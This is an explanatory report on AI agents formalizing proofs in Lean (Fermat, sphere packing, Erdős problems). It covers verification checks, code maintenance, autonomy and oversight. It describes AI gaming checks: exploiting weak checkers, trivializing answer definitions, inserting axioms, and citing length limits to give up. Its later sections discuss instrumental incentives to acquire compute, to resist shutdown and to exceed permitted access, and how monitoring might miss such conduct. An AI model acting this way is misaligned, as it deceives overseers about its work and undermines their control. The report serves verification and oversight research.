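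It is less clear whether people should steer the proofs. Miller removed a serious obstacle by returning to Dobrushin's argument, but LeanMarathon got past a comparable one on Problem 1196 without human help. Nobody knows whether Claude Code would have found Dobrushin's argument on its own, or how long that would have taken.

There is very little controlled evidence on whether stepping in helps. The closest test is Archon's comparison of two branches, with one run each. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no controlled comparison for Lea, and the Fuse developers measured the effects of almost none of their design changes.

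Collins and colleagues ran a controlled experiment between May and August 2025, but it tested whether AI helps people formalize proofs, not whether people help AI during long runs. Seven participants each formalized six proofs, three with AI tools and three without. Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. The effect on time was unclear, with an interval from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost per problem.

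One participant left most of the work to AI and got only one problem right. That person also had little experience with Lean or mathematics, so the poor result could be due to the hands-off approach, the inexperience or the tools of mid-2025.

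## What must people still check and repair after a run ends?

When a run ends with no `sorry` left, someone still has to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem and that nothing in it has made Lean accept an invalid proof. If other people want to build on the code, someone also has to tidy it and keep it working as Lean changes. Software can do much of this work, but no proof checker can determine whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant.

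### An accepted proof of the wrong statement

In Jason Rute's example from Gauss's prime number project, Lean reads `1/2 < 1` as a statement about natural numbers, where 1/2 is 0, unless someone writes `(1/2 : ℝ)`. The intended statement about the real number ½ happens to be true as well, but that is luck. Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem two_halves : 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 := by norm_num
```

The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because Lean rounds natural-number division down, so each half becomes 0, and 0 + 0 is 0. Only a reader who knows this rule would see that the theorem isn't about halves. If a main theorem contains an error like this, the project has proved a different result from the one intended.

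### What each check covers

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding proofs that pass a check, so a system can produce a misleading proof without bad intentions. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, worries that a model trained against a weak checker could learn to exploit it, for example by switching off the kernel whenever it rejects a proof.

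| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | The kernel accepted this proof | That nothing the proof imports has a `sorry` or a false axiom |
| `#print axioms` | A list of every axiom the proof uses, including hidden `sorry`s | That the code hasn't tampered with Lean |
| lean4checker | A second pass of the stored proofs through the kernel | That the code hasn't changed what the statement means |
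| SafeVerify | A comparison with a reference file | The imported files, unless someone checks them too |
| Comparator | A sandbox, and a comparison of everything the statement depends on | The reference file, the sandbox and the kernel |
| Comparator with nanoda | A second kernel | The reference file, the sandbox, and that the two kernels don't share a bug |

The axiom report catches more than forgotten `sorry`s. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published gets Lean's check marks by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code, but the report lists the extra axiom it needs. Claude's proof uses no such axiom, so that bug can't affect it. Rute (2025) pointed out in an earlier thread that the report is user-interface code that may have bugs, and argued that a strict checker shouldn't rely on it.

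SafeVerify compares two compiled files. The first contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the second should contain the same theorem with a real proof. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a page in Lean's package directory, the tool checks that the statements match, that finished definitions haven't changed and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. It rejects anything that uses `native_decide`, so Aristotle's released proofs of olympiad Problems 3 and 4 would fail as they stand. By default, it rechecks only the submitted file, not the files it imports. This is awkward for large projects, so Rute suggested joining all of Gauss's prime number files into one.

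The comparator comes from the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works:

1. It builds the reference file and the proof in a sandbox, so that code in the proof can't interfere with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports both to a simpler format, because an attacker could corrupt Lean's own compiled files.
3. It checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on is the same in both.
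4. It checks the axioms against a list of permitted ones.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through nanoda.

Henrik Böving, who developed the comparator, said in October 2025 that one proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core. Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour.

Checking a proof with a second kernel guards against bugs in the first. Nanoda is an independent version of Lean's kernel written in Rust, so a programming mistake in one is unlikely to be in the other. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another version, written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib. Writing it in Lean also let Carneiro start to prove in Lean that parts of the kernel are correct.

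If the reference file contains `(1/2 : ℝ) < 1` and an agent proves `1/2 < 1`, the comparator rejects the proof because the statements differ. But if the person who wrote the reference file forgot the `ℝ`, every check in the table will pass. With the comparator, a person has to read only one short file instead of possibly millions of lines of code, but that file has to be right. Rute expects reference files to contain mistakes quite often. He suggested that software could extract the files from finished AI proofs. Böving thought this could easily go wrong, since the comparator relies on someone trustworthy having written the file.

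### When the answer is part of the proof

Some problems ask the solver to supply an answer as well as a proof, and the reference file then has to leave a gap in a definition. Reservoir gives an example like this one:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := by sorry
```

The solver is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove that the choice is right. That would settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. But a solver can also write this:

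```
def Answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which takes one step to prove. The comparator would accept it, so its instructions require that someone or something else always check answers of this sort.

Olympiad Problem 4 has the same weakness. Its answer is a set of numbers, and a solver could "find" it by defining the set as all the numbers that meet the problem's condition. Joseph Myers raised this when Böving described the comparator. One remedy is for a person to approve the answer first and write it into the reference file, so that the solver has to prove that particular answer.

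### From 29,511 cards to one build

When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Lean had checked only the individual cards. The mark therefore meant that every check had succeeded and that the platform had linked the results correctly.

Separate checks can all succeed without proving anything. Here are two invented cards:

```
-- Card A imports the statement of card B
theorem A : 2 = 5 := by
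  have h : 3 = 6 := B
  omega

-- Card B imports the statement of card A
theorem B : 3 = 6 := by
  have h : 2 = 5 := A
  omega
```

Each proof is valid if the other card is true (`omega` is an arithmetic tactic that can derive anything from a false equation). Prove2Me is supposed to keep its graph free of such loops, but an outsider would want to confirm this.

According to Anthropic, the team rechecked the proof in several stages:

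- **18 August.** The team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, outside the platform. An agent had set out the plan the night before. Each proof had to match its card's statement and use only the three standard axioms and the cards it declared, and the graph had to be free of loops.
- **19 August.** The team built the whole tree as a single Lean project. Lean refuses circular imports, so two cards like A and B would have stopped the build. The build also fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three.
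- **Afterwards.** The comparator checked the released files against a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, accepted every declaration as well.

The agent had expected that removing duplicates to get a single build would take about a week. The team had the build within two days, so the agent had again greatly overestimated the time needed.

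Buzzard also looked for code that tampers with Lean. He asked an agent to flag every line in the repository that wasn't part of a definition or a proof, since such code would probably be there. The Next Web reports that the agent flagged about 100 lines. Buzzard read them and found that they defined a convenience tactic. This check relies on the agent having flagged everything, but the comparator and nanoda cover much of the same risk.

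### Why a bad definition can't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem

The reference file specifies only the final statement. Claude's agents wrote the many definitions below it, and people didn't have to approve each one.

Suppose the agents had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve counts as modular. They could then prove in one line that the Frey curve is modular. But they must also prove that it is *not* modular, and under this definition they could do that only by finding another way to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A definition that is too strict would make it just as hard to prove that the curve is modular. If the agents can prove both claims using the same definition, they have a real contradiction, even if that definition differs from the standard one.

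A definition in Lean works like an abbreviation. One could replace "modular" and every other term the agents introduced with the full text of its definition. The proof would become longer, but its last line would stay the same, because *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ ≠ *z*ⁿ doesn't use any of those terms. As an extra check, the team's build derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's version.

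The intermediate theorems don't have this protection. The repository's notes on limitations warn against citing its versions of Mazur's, Ribet's or Wiles's theorems as formalizations of the general results. Anyone who wants to use one in another project has to read its definitions first.

### When the final statement needs new definitions

The sphere packing theorem is harder to check because its statement uses terms that aren't in Mathlib. It says that `SpherePackingConstant 8` equals `E8Packing.density`. To know what that means, a reader has to follow about eight definitions, which Hariharan and colleagues set out in their paper. One of them says which points the packing covers. In simplified form, it is:

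```
def SpherePacking.balls (S : SpherePacking d) :=
  ⋃ x : S.centers, ball x (S.separation / 2)
```

If someone forgets the `/ 2`, the balls have radius √2 instead of √2/2, because the centres in E8 are at least √2 apart. Every point in eight-dimensional space is within distance 1 of some point of E8, so the enlarged balls overlap and cover the whole space, and the density of E8 comes out as 1. No packing can have a density above 1, so the theorem reduces to 1 = 1.

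That is far easier to prove than Viazovska's theorem. Lean and nanoda would both accept the proof, and the axiom report would list nothing unusual. The comparator would also pass it if the reference file had the same mistake.

The intended proof would probably expose the error, because it shows that both densities are π⁴/384, or about 0.25. But the main theorem doesn't include that number, so a system that only has to remove the last `sorry` could use an easier proof that the error allows, without anyone noticing. Proving a few known values separately helps, since any mathematician would notice an E8 density of 1.

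In this project, people wrote the definitions before Gauss started, and the team checked afterwards that Gauss hadn't changed them. When agents also write the definitions, as in many newer projects, someone has to read them just as carefully.

Rute suggested another safeguard for theorems that are easy to state. Someone writes the statement again without looking at the AI's version, then tries to prove the new statement using the AI's theorem. If the AI's version is too weak, the proof should fail. This won't catch a mistake that appears in both versions, and people who have read the same textbook may well make the same mistake.

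Even when the formal statement is correct, people still have to work out which argument Lean has checked. The sphere packing project followed a modified version of Viazovska's proof that used Seewoo Lee's argument for the inequalities. Gauss produced so much code that Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely it followed the intended proof. Gauss's result therefore proves the theorem without confirming every step of Viazovska's original paper.

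### Cleaning up after Gauss

Hariharan and colleagues found it harder to cut the finished proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000 than to generate it. They describe several habits that made the code difficult to maintain:

- Gauss repeated the same pattern of steps in many places, where a person would usually have turned it into a lemma.
- Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Such proofs compile slowly and are hard to repair.
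- It stated and proved trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2.
- It proved special cases of results that were already in Mathlib.
- It introduced many small definitions without the basic lemmas that would let other people use them.

One special case involved the Fourier transform of a Gaussian, the bell-shaped function *e*^(−π*ax*²). In one dimension, its transform is *e*^(−π*x*²/*a*)/√*a* for every positive *a*. Someone who knows the general formula is in Mathlib can apply it with *a* = 2 or *a* = 3 in one line, but Gauss sometimes proved the result again for a particular value. The extra proofs are correct, but they add code to compile and repair.

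These habits are understandable in a system whose task is to finish one theorem, because a reusable lemma takes extra work now and helps only later, possibly in someone else's project. Aryal's measurements suggest that OpenAI's proofs have the same problem to some extent, although those proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they use more automated tactics.

Lean and Mathlib also keep changing, which can break finished proofs. In the forum thread where Poiroux answered questions about Gauss's prime number project, the Lean developer Kim Morrison reported that one of the project's files produced an error with newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. Morrison considered it essential for autoformalization systems to repair their own proofs after upgrades and wanted to see Gauss do it.

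### What happened to the Fermat code after one update?

Anthropic has published Claude's own assessment of the Fermat code, written about two weeks after the run. It is unusually frank about the code's defects. Most of the figures below come from this assessment and so from the developer, but Buzzard separately measured the code's length at 13.4 million lines and timed the build.

| | Fermat proof | Mathlib |
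|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 13.5 million | About a sixth as many |
| Files longer than 1,500 lines | More than 900 | 2 |
| Exceptions to the limit on computation | In about 11,700 files | 5 lines |
| Explanations in the code | None | Required for every definition and major theorem |
| Time to compile | 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores | Nearly 20 times shorter, according to Buzzard |

The build uses about 563 core-hours. An ordinary eight-core laptop would need almost three days and far more memory than it has, since the team's machine had 512 GiB. The proof is about six times as long as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so an average line takes roughly three times as long. Some proofs raise Lean's limit on computation to 2,000 times the default, and some remove it.

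Much of the code is duplicated. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are identical to a statement in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

Much of this duplication comes from the way Prove2Me divides the work. An agent can import another card's theorem, but not the helper lemmas inside its proof, which stay in that card's file. An agent that needs one of those lemmas has to copy it, prove it again or post it as a new card. The same separation let dozens of agents work without disturbing one another.

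Generated preambles that switch off parts of Mathlib's automation make up 31% of the code by size. The tactic `simp`, for example, simplifies a goal using every library lemma with a certain tag. If someone tags one more lemma, `simp` may stop at a different expression, and the next line of the proof may fail. The preambles make this happen less often by keeping each proof's environment fixed.

When the team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) had to change, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. At ten minutes each, these repairs would take about 945 hours, or nearly six months for one full-time person.

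The update came within about two weeks of the run, so agents presumably did most of the repairs. That partly answers Morrison's concern, because it suggests AI systems can keep even this code working. But somebody has to pay for repairs after every major update. If nobody does, the proof will still compile with the old version of Lean, but it will become increasingly hard to use in new projects.

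### Why Mathlib wouldn't accept the code

Mathlib's mechanical rules limit the length of lines and files, require standard headers and explanations, and discourage proofs that exceed the normal limit on computation. A program could fix the headers and line breaks. Explanations are harder to restore because, before release, the team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping.

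The larger obstacle is that Mathlib is meant to contain each theorem once, in its general form, whereas Claude proved the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Claude's definition of "modular" applies to a particular equation for a curve, but one curve has many equations. For example, if *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, then setting *X* = 4*x* and *Y* = 8*y* gives *Y*² = 64*y*² = 64*x*³ − 64*x* = *X*³ − 16*X*, which describes the same curve. A general library needs a definition that gives the same answer for both equations and a proof that it does, and tidying the existing files won't supply either.

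Mathlib also requires contributors to disclose their use of language models and to understand everything an AI has written for them. Nobody could meet the second requirement for 13 million lines of uncommented code. The rule protects the maintainers, who will have to answer questions about the code and change it long after the contributor has left.

Mathlib's reviewers are already short of time. The Next Web reports that the library has around 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Buzzard, one of the maintainers, says the library doesn't currently accept AI reviews, and that reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. One person reading 10,000 lines a day would need almost three years to get through the Fermat proof, even without its boilerplate.

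In its assessment, Claude proposes a more realistic use for the code. People could write general versions of the parts that Mathlib lacks, such as modular curves and their Jacobians, and consult Claude's files as worked examples. They would still have to design the definitions, but they would know that at least one route through the details works.

### Is a bare formal proof worth anything?

Avigad calls the formalization of the eight-dimensional sphere packing theorem "close to worthless" on its own. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, so a formal proof added almost no certainty. The participants wanted to understand Viazovska's argument better and to build libraries for later work. Gauss's code did little for either aim, at least before people began to revise it.

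Buzzard takes a similar view of the formal Fermat proof, writing that it "adds nothing" to the literature it follows. According to The Next Web, he puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9% and says most number theorists would put it at 100%. By his estimate, a formal proof can add at most a tenth of a percentage point of confidence.

But he thinks it shows something important about formalization. In a statement that Anthropic published, he says such output is now "robust enough to be built upon" and that the techniques will reduce referees' workload. Both claims bear directly on Avigad's objection, although they weren't a reply to it.

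The first claim has some support. The Fermat proof has many layers, and agents kept using theorems that other agents had proved. Gauss's 24-dimensional proof also built on code Gauss had generated for dimension 8. In both cases, though, the same company's system wrote the earlier code and built on it. The evidence would be more convincing if another group used Claude's modular curves to prove something new. That group would have to accept the restricted definitions and at least part of the build time, and it might decide to start again.

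The case for refereeing is stronger, because the result is often in doubt. Anthropic notes that a prize offered for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. A prize committee today could publish a reference file and ask entrants for Lean code that passes the comparator, so nobody would have to read the wrong proofs. A journal could do something similar for AI-generated papers, which are appearing faster than referees can read them.

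Formalization can also find errors in published work. One of LeanMarathon's agents found a gap in a proof about an Erdős problem, which was worth finding no matter how untidy the resulting code was. Avigad's word "worthless" therefore seems right for the formalization of a famous theorem that experts have checked for years, but wrong for that of a new proof that nobody has checked.

Referees would still have to read the formal statement and any new definitions, and judge whether the result is interesting and whether the paper explains it. Anthropic says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation written for people. A failed formalization can also be hard to interpret. In 1993, a reviewer's question exposed the gap in Wiles's first proof about two months into the checking. An agent might have got stuck at the same step, but the people running it would have had to work out whether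 the proof was wrong or the agent just couldn't formalize it.

Better tools may eventually fix the messy code Avigad complains about. Agents already compress and repair proofs, and they could learn to write general lemmas too. It is less clear that they can serve his other purpose, understanding. The sphere packing team wanted to understand the proof by working through it, and a finished proof from someone else doesn't give them that.

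He also reports the team's fear that a company would declare the project done, leaving no incentive to improve the code. Buzzard notes in a blog post, reposted on bubbles.town, that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last unformalized item on a well-known list of 100 theorems. There is now less glory in formalizing it again. So far, people have kept working. The sphere packing team is revising Gauss's code, the prime number volunteers started their own version of the strong theorem, and Buzzard is continuing with his library. But all three projects were under way before the AI systems finished, and the fear is more likely to come true for theorems that an AI system formalizes before any group of people has started.

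## Which decisions did the systems make for themselves, and does that amount to pursuing a goal?

A system can write every line of a proof without help and still have no say in what it proves. Whether these systems pursued a goal depends partly on which decisions people left to them, and "autonomous" can refer to at least five sorts. Hao Huang's theorem about hypercubes provides an example of each:

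- Proof steps: how to prove a given statement, such as Cauchy's interlace theorem.
- Intermediate statements: which lemmas to prove on the way, such as the one about the signed table's eigenvalues.
- Strategy and priorities: whether to use eigenvalues at all, and which lemma to attempt first.
- Target: whether to prove Huang's theorem or something else.
- Stopping: when to give up on a lemma, and when to end the run.

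In the table below, D (documented) means a public record made during the run, such as a log, a dated excerpt or a repository's history, shows the system making at least one decision of that kind. C (claimed) means the evidence is the developer's later account. "Both" means people and the system each made some of these decisions.

| Run | Proof steps | Intermediate statements | Strategy and priorities | Target | Stopping |
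|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, olympiad | System (C) | System (C) | System (C) | People | Not stated |
| Gauss, strong prime number theorem | System (C) | Mostly people | Mostly people | People | System, for single lemmas (C) |
| Gauss, dimension 8 | System (C) | Both (C) | Both (C) | People | Not stated |
| Gauss, dimension 24 | System (C) | System (C) | System (C) | People | Not stated |
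| Claude Code, plasma theorem | System (D) | System (D) | Both (D) | People | People |
| Archon, Anderson's question | System (C) | System (C) | System (C) | People | Not stated |
| LeanMarathon, Erdős problems | System (D) | System (D) | System, in an order the harness sets (D) | People | Harness (D) |
| Claude, Fermat's Last Theorem | System (D) | System (D) | Both (D) | People | System, for single statements (D) |

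People chose the target in every run. Harmonic and Math Inc released finished code, which doesn't show who decided what, so their rows have no D. The D marks for the Fermat run come from excerpts, most of which Claude selected. These excerpts show that agents made such decisions, but not how often or how well.

The closest any system came to choosing its own target was in a run that wasn't a formalization. In a post on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic describes how Claude came across a new result while attempting a task. Claude then had helper agents look for counterexamples and re-prove the result from scratch. It volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, but people could still reject these proposals.

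### How agents chose what to work on

The most interesting decisions in the Fermat run were about which routes to follow and which to drop. Early on Day 9, an agent was trying to show that the size *n* of a group of symmetries divides a certain whole number *m*. It found that a related function has exactly *m* zeros on a circle, and that the symmetries move every zero. The zeros therefore come in sets of *n*, so *n* divides *m*.

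The agent called this "a beautiful route" and checked that it still worked if some zeros were repeated. But the argument needs an exact count of the zeros, and the project had proved only that there were finitely many. The agent decided that proving the count would be too much work and went back to its original plan.

On the evening of Day 10, an agent wrote of one hard statement that it had "parked it rather than sink a night into it". It replaced the statement with an algebraic version that could use results the project already had. The same agent had expected another statement to be a fairly big job, but a reviewer then suggested a way to derive it in a few lines from two finished lemmas. In both cases the agent weighed the likely effort against what the project needed. However, Anthropic's timeline includes these excerpts partly because they make a good story.

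LeanMarathon's record is less selective because the reports and patches are on GitHub. Its agents reopened one lemma about random chains of numbers in ten rounds. Up to round 21, the Refiner, the agent that repairs the blueprint, collected several facts from analysis into one package that later lemmas could use. In round 25 it split the package up again to follow the order of the paper, which broke four finished proofs. The harness replaced each broken proof with a `sorry` placeholder, and the run eventually proved them all. The Refiner could change its approach, but it couldn't give up on this theorem and move on to another.

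### Did the persistence come from the model or the harness?

By a fairly weak test, a system pursues a goal if it keeps working towards the same result, changes its approach when one fails, and recognizes when it has succeeded. The Fermat system as a whole passed this test. The final theorem was at the top of the graph from the first day, and agents changed their approach to proving it many times.

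The agents also checked whether they had succeeded. Thirty-nine seconds after Lean accepted the last open statement, an agent saw that no statements under the final theorem were still open and decided to query the platform every ten seconds. Over the next minute, four other agents looked up the theorem's status for themselves, and one wrote, "This is the campaign's goal".

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in total, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, or 97%. That is a high proportion for dozens of agents working in parallel. But the total leaves out statements that agents posted and never proved, and theorems from a long detour still count as used if the final proof depends on them.

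The failed attempts are the first evidence for crediting the harness. Anthropic says the graph on Prove2Me was particularly helpful for "mitigating memory degradation". If every agent had been replaced with a fresh copy on Day 6, the new agents could have read the graph and carried on, whereas deleting the graph would probably have left the old agents as lost as before.

This suggests that the persistence came from the graph, although nobody tested this, and the failed attempts may have used a different model. In a smaller test, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions and the Prove2Me platform to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. This shows that the platform can also work on a small scale, but there was no attempt without it for comparison.

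Other projects provide clearer evidence that models tended to give up. Before Archon had a separate planning agent, the agent writing Lean sometimes "refused to push forward", according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Even with the planning agent, Archon tended to put off difficult statements by searching for loosely related material, and telling it to persist with a particular statement was enough to make it noticeably faster.

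In LeanMarathon, persistence is partly a piece of ordinary software called a stop hook:

1. An agent finishes its work, submits a patch and tries to exit.
2. The hook waits to see whether the patch passes the automatic gate and joins the shared file.
3. If the gate rejects the patch, the hook stops the agent from exiting, shows it the error logs and tells it to fix the problem and submit again.

The gate also rejects any lemma that no later result uses, even if Lean accepts it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues write that this check "enforces goal-directedness" without reading the mathematics. The instructions for Workers, the agents that prove single lemmas, also forbid them to report a lemma as blocked "merely because the proof is substantial".

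The same group gave Aristotle the paper on Problem 1196 without such a harness and let it decide when to stop. Aristotle produced a 24-line file whose only theorem ended in `sorry`. It wrote in its report that Math Inc had already formalized the proof, and cited this as a sign that such work "typically requires a dedicated team effort".

Sometimes a person kept the system working. In the run on the zeta function, the human input was mostly messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress.

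The developers' usual problem was that agents stopped too early or wandered off, not that they refused to stop. This evidence is about particular models, and later ones may differ. In the Fermat run, agents labelled some parts of the proof "weeks" or "months" and worked on them anyway, but the excerpts don't show whether the model, the harness or Peng's messages led them to continue.

Where the persistence comes from matters to anyone who wants to stop the system, because a tendency that a model learnt in training is much harder to find or remove than a stop hook, which a team can read and delete. The Fermat system as a whole pursued a goal, at least in the weak sense above, but nothing published shows that any one agent would have kept pursuing it without the graph.

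### Does a proof checker remove the reasons for misbehaving?

A common worry about AI systems with goals is that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both make success more likely. One could argue that proof search is an exception:

1. People fix the target, and the system can't change it.
2. The checker alone decides whether the system has succeeded. Money and influence can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.
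3. The system can only write proof text, so it can't affect anything else.
4. Therefore it has no reason to seek resources or resist interference.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how much computing power went into finding it, but the chance of finding one does. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. A system that can make 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and one that can make 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. If someone switches the system off after 50 attempts, it loses the chance to succeed on a later one.

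A system that cared only about whether Lean accepts its proofs would therefore still have a reason to want more computing power and to keep running. Under the third premise, it would have no means of acting on that reason. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is the least accurate of the three for the runs in the table.

#### Is the target fixed?

A harness can lock the statement to be proved. On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a posted statement, and according to Chen and colleagues the platform accepts a proof only if its type matches the target's exactly. LeanMarathon's editing tool rejects any attempt by a Worker to change the statement it is proving.

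At first, nothing in Ilin's plasma project prevented Claude Code from weakening the theorem by adding assumptions. The agent could do this simply by following the easiest path to code without a `sorry`, even if it had no preference for a different theorem.

Even when the final statement is fixed, agents may choose most of the smaller targets. In the Fermat run, people wrote one statement and the agents wrote nearly all of the other 29,500 or so. This doesn't put the correctness of the final theorem at risk, but whoever chooses the smaller targets controls how the system spends its time.

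#### Does the checker alone decide?

An agent has to satisfy Lean, an automatic gate, other agents that review its statements, and rules about when it may stop. It can satisfy some of these without doing the work. In the thread where Poiroux answered questions about Gauss, Matthew Ballard relayed a podcast remark that GPT-5 tended to insert axioms into Lean code.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that Workers in the early version of LeanMarathon "gamed" its length limit by citing it when there was no real fault. "Gamed" may be too harsh, because a Worker that did expect a very long proof would have filed the same report. Still, the limit gave Workers an accepted way to give up.

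Agents can also prove nearly trivial statements. The proof for Problem 164 needed a random process that moves between numbers in a particular way. A Worker wrote a condition to describe this process, but a process that never moves would also have satisfied it. The agents caught and repaired this error, unlike the dummy number field in the failed run on OpenAI's disproof.

The premise is therefore more accurate when the checks closely match what people want. For the final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, a one-line target, a list of permitted axioms and a second kernel leave very little room for cheating. The checks are much weaker when an agent reports on its progress or claims that a lemma is blocked.

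#### Can the agents only write proofs?

Most of the systems could do a good deal more:

- Archon searched the web for papers, and Gauss searched the literature while working on dimension 24.
- Archon could ask Google's Gemini for a quick argument or start Rethlas, the group's proof-finding system, on a longer one. Its developers presumably paid for both.
- Tactics are programs, so every agent that compiled its Lean code was running programs it had written or chosen.
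- The Fermat agents reviewed one another's statements, handed over difficult tasks and answered questions in the team's chat.
- They also moved effort from one part of the proof to another when they revised their estimates.

An agent that can search the web and send messages could in principle ask for more computing power or persuade a colleague not to stop a run. LeanMarathon's agents could do much less, because they had no web access, worked in a restricted sandbox and could change only certain parts of one file. They could submit patches and file reports on GitHub, but the gate had to approve every patch. Archon's developers, by contrast, wanted to give their agent "maximal autonomy". Both systems were formalizing research mathematics in Lean, so the difference comes from the harness, not from proof search itself.

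Two mild cases give a little evidence about what happened when agents couldn't get a source they needed. Archon couldn't get some papers behind paywalls, so a person downloaded them. On a separate question about algebraic groups, Rethlas couldn't download a book for copyright reasons. It used a survey of the book instead, and cited a theorem there whose statement didn't quite contain the fact it needed. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* doesn't report either system trying to get around the restrictions, but both had another way to continue.

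### Does it help that the task was narrow?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the agents used their freedom for one narrow task. They looked for papers because they needed a lemma, and they sent messages to get statements checked. Once Lean accepts the theorem, the task is finished and more agents wouldn't help, whereas a goal such as making as much money as possible has no such end point.

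Events on the last evening of the Fermat run support this reply. After the platform marked the theorem proved, the agents turned to the independent recheck. The agent that answered the team member's question tried to avoid "over-claiming to colleagues". Nothing in the timeline suggests that the agents looked for a way to keep the run going or started proving something else.

The reply is weaker before the theorem is proved. A narrow task can be so hard that a system could use almost unlimited resources on it. The Fermat agents generated six billion tokens with their developer's approval, so they had little need to look for more. The timeline includes no case of an agent running short of computing power or learning that someone planned to end the run, so one can't tell whether the agents would have accepted a limit that stopped them from finishing.

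People interrupted agents in some projects; engineers on the Poincaré project, for example, cut off unproductive attempts. But an agent that drops one lemma can still work towards the same theorem, so it has little reason to object. Telling it to abandon the theorem altogether would be a better test of whether it is pursuing a goal.

A narrower version of the argument seems right. A prover with a locked target, a strict checker and access only to its proof file has few ways to cause harm, even if it pursues its goal very persistently. LeanMarathon comes fairly close to this setup. The Fermat agents and Archon had more freedom, so any confidence in them has to come from how they behaved.

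### Would anyone have noticed misconduct?

Nobody appears to have reported an agent in these runs taking computing power without permission or resisting an attempt to stop it. The lack of reports is less reassuring if nobody checked for such behavior. Checking is reasonable because developers have reported agents exceeding their permitted access in long runs outside mathematics.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that misconduct of this kind happened in a run, and that the public has seen no reports of it. If investigators searched the logs and had a 90% chance of finding and reporting any misconduct, the lack of reports lowers the chance that it happened to about 1%. If nobody searched, and misconduct had only a 5% chance of coming to light by accident, the lack of reports lowers it only to about 9.5%.

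The finished proof gives little evidence of how an agent behaved while producing it. Lean's checks can show that the agent proved the right theorem, but the code doesn't record which websites it visited, what it told other agents or how much computing power it used. Kevin Buzzard's search of the Fermat code for signs of tampering could catch an attempt to fool Lean, but not misbehaviour that left no trace in the files.

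The monitoring that developers describe mostly concerns the mathematics:

- For Archon's two runs on the FirstProof problems, a mathematician read progress reports and some Lean code for about twenty minutes a day, then spent about five minutes per problem on the final statements and definitions.
- Poiroux says that Math Inc's staff checked critical Lean statements and revised the blueprint when Gauss got stuck.
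- LeanMarathon's developers read the agents' working logs. They found that Workers relied heavily on automatic proof search with no time limit, and they introduced one.

The LeanMarathon team was trying to improve its harness, not looking for misconduct. But it reports more bad habits in its agents than most developers do, including the excuses about length. Its agents may have behaved worse than others, or the team may have looked more closely and written down what it found.

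Anthropic's timeline is partly meant to describe how Claude "behaved during the run". It includes mistakes, corrections and some excitement, but it doesn't mention a search for misconduct. Anthropic may still have carried one out. Current advice on reporting wouldn't necessarily prompt developers to mention such a search. Jiang and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for judging AI mathematics, including records of resources and human contributions, but none is specifically about whether agents stayed within their permissions.

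The Fermat run's six billion tokens are about 4.5 billion words, which would take a person 34 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The published excerpts probably come to about 20,000 tokens, or one in 300,000. Other AI systems could screen the rest, but Anthropic doesn't say in either of its accounts whether any did.
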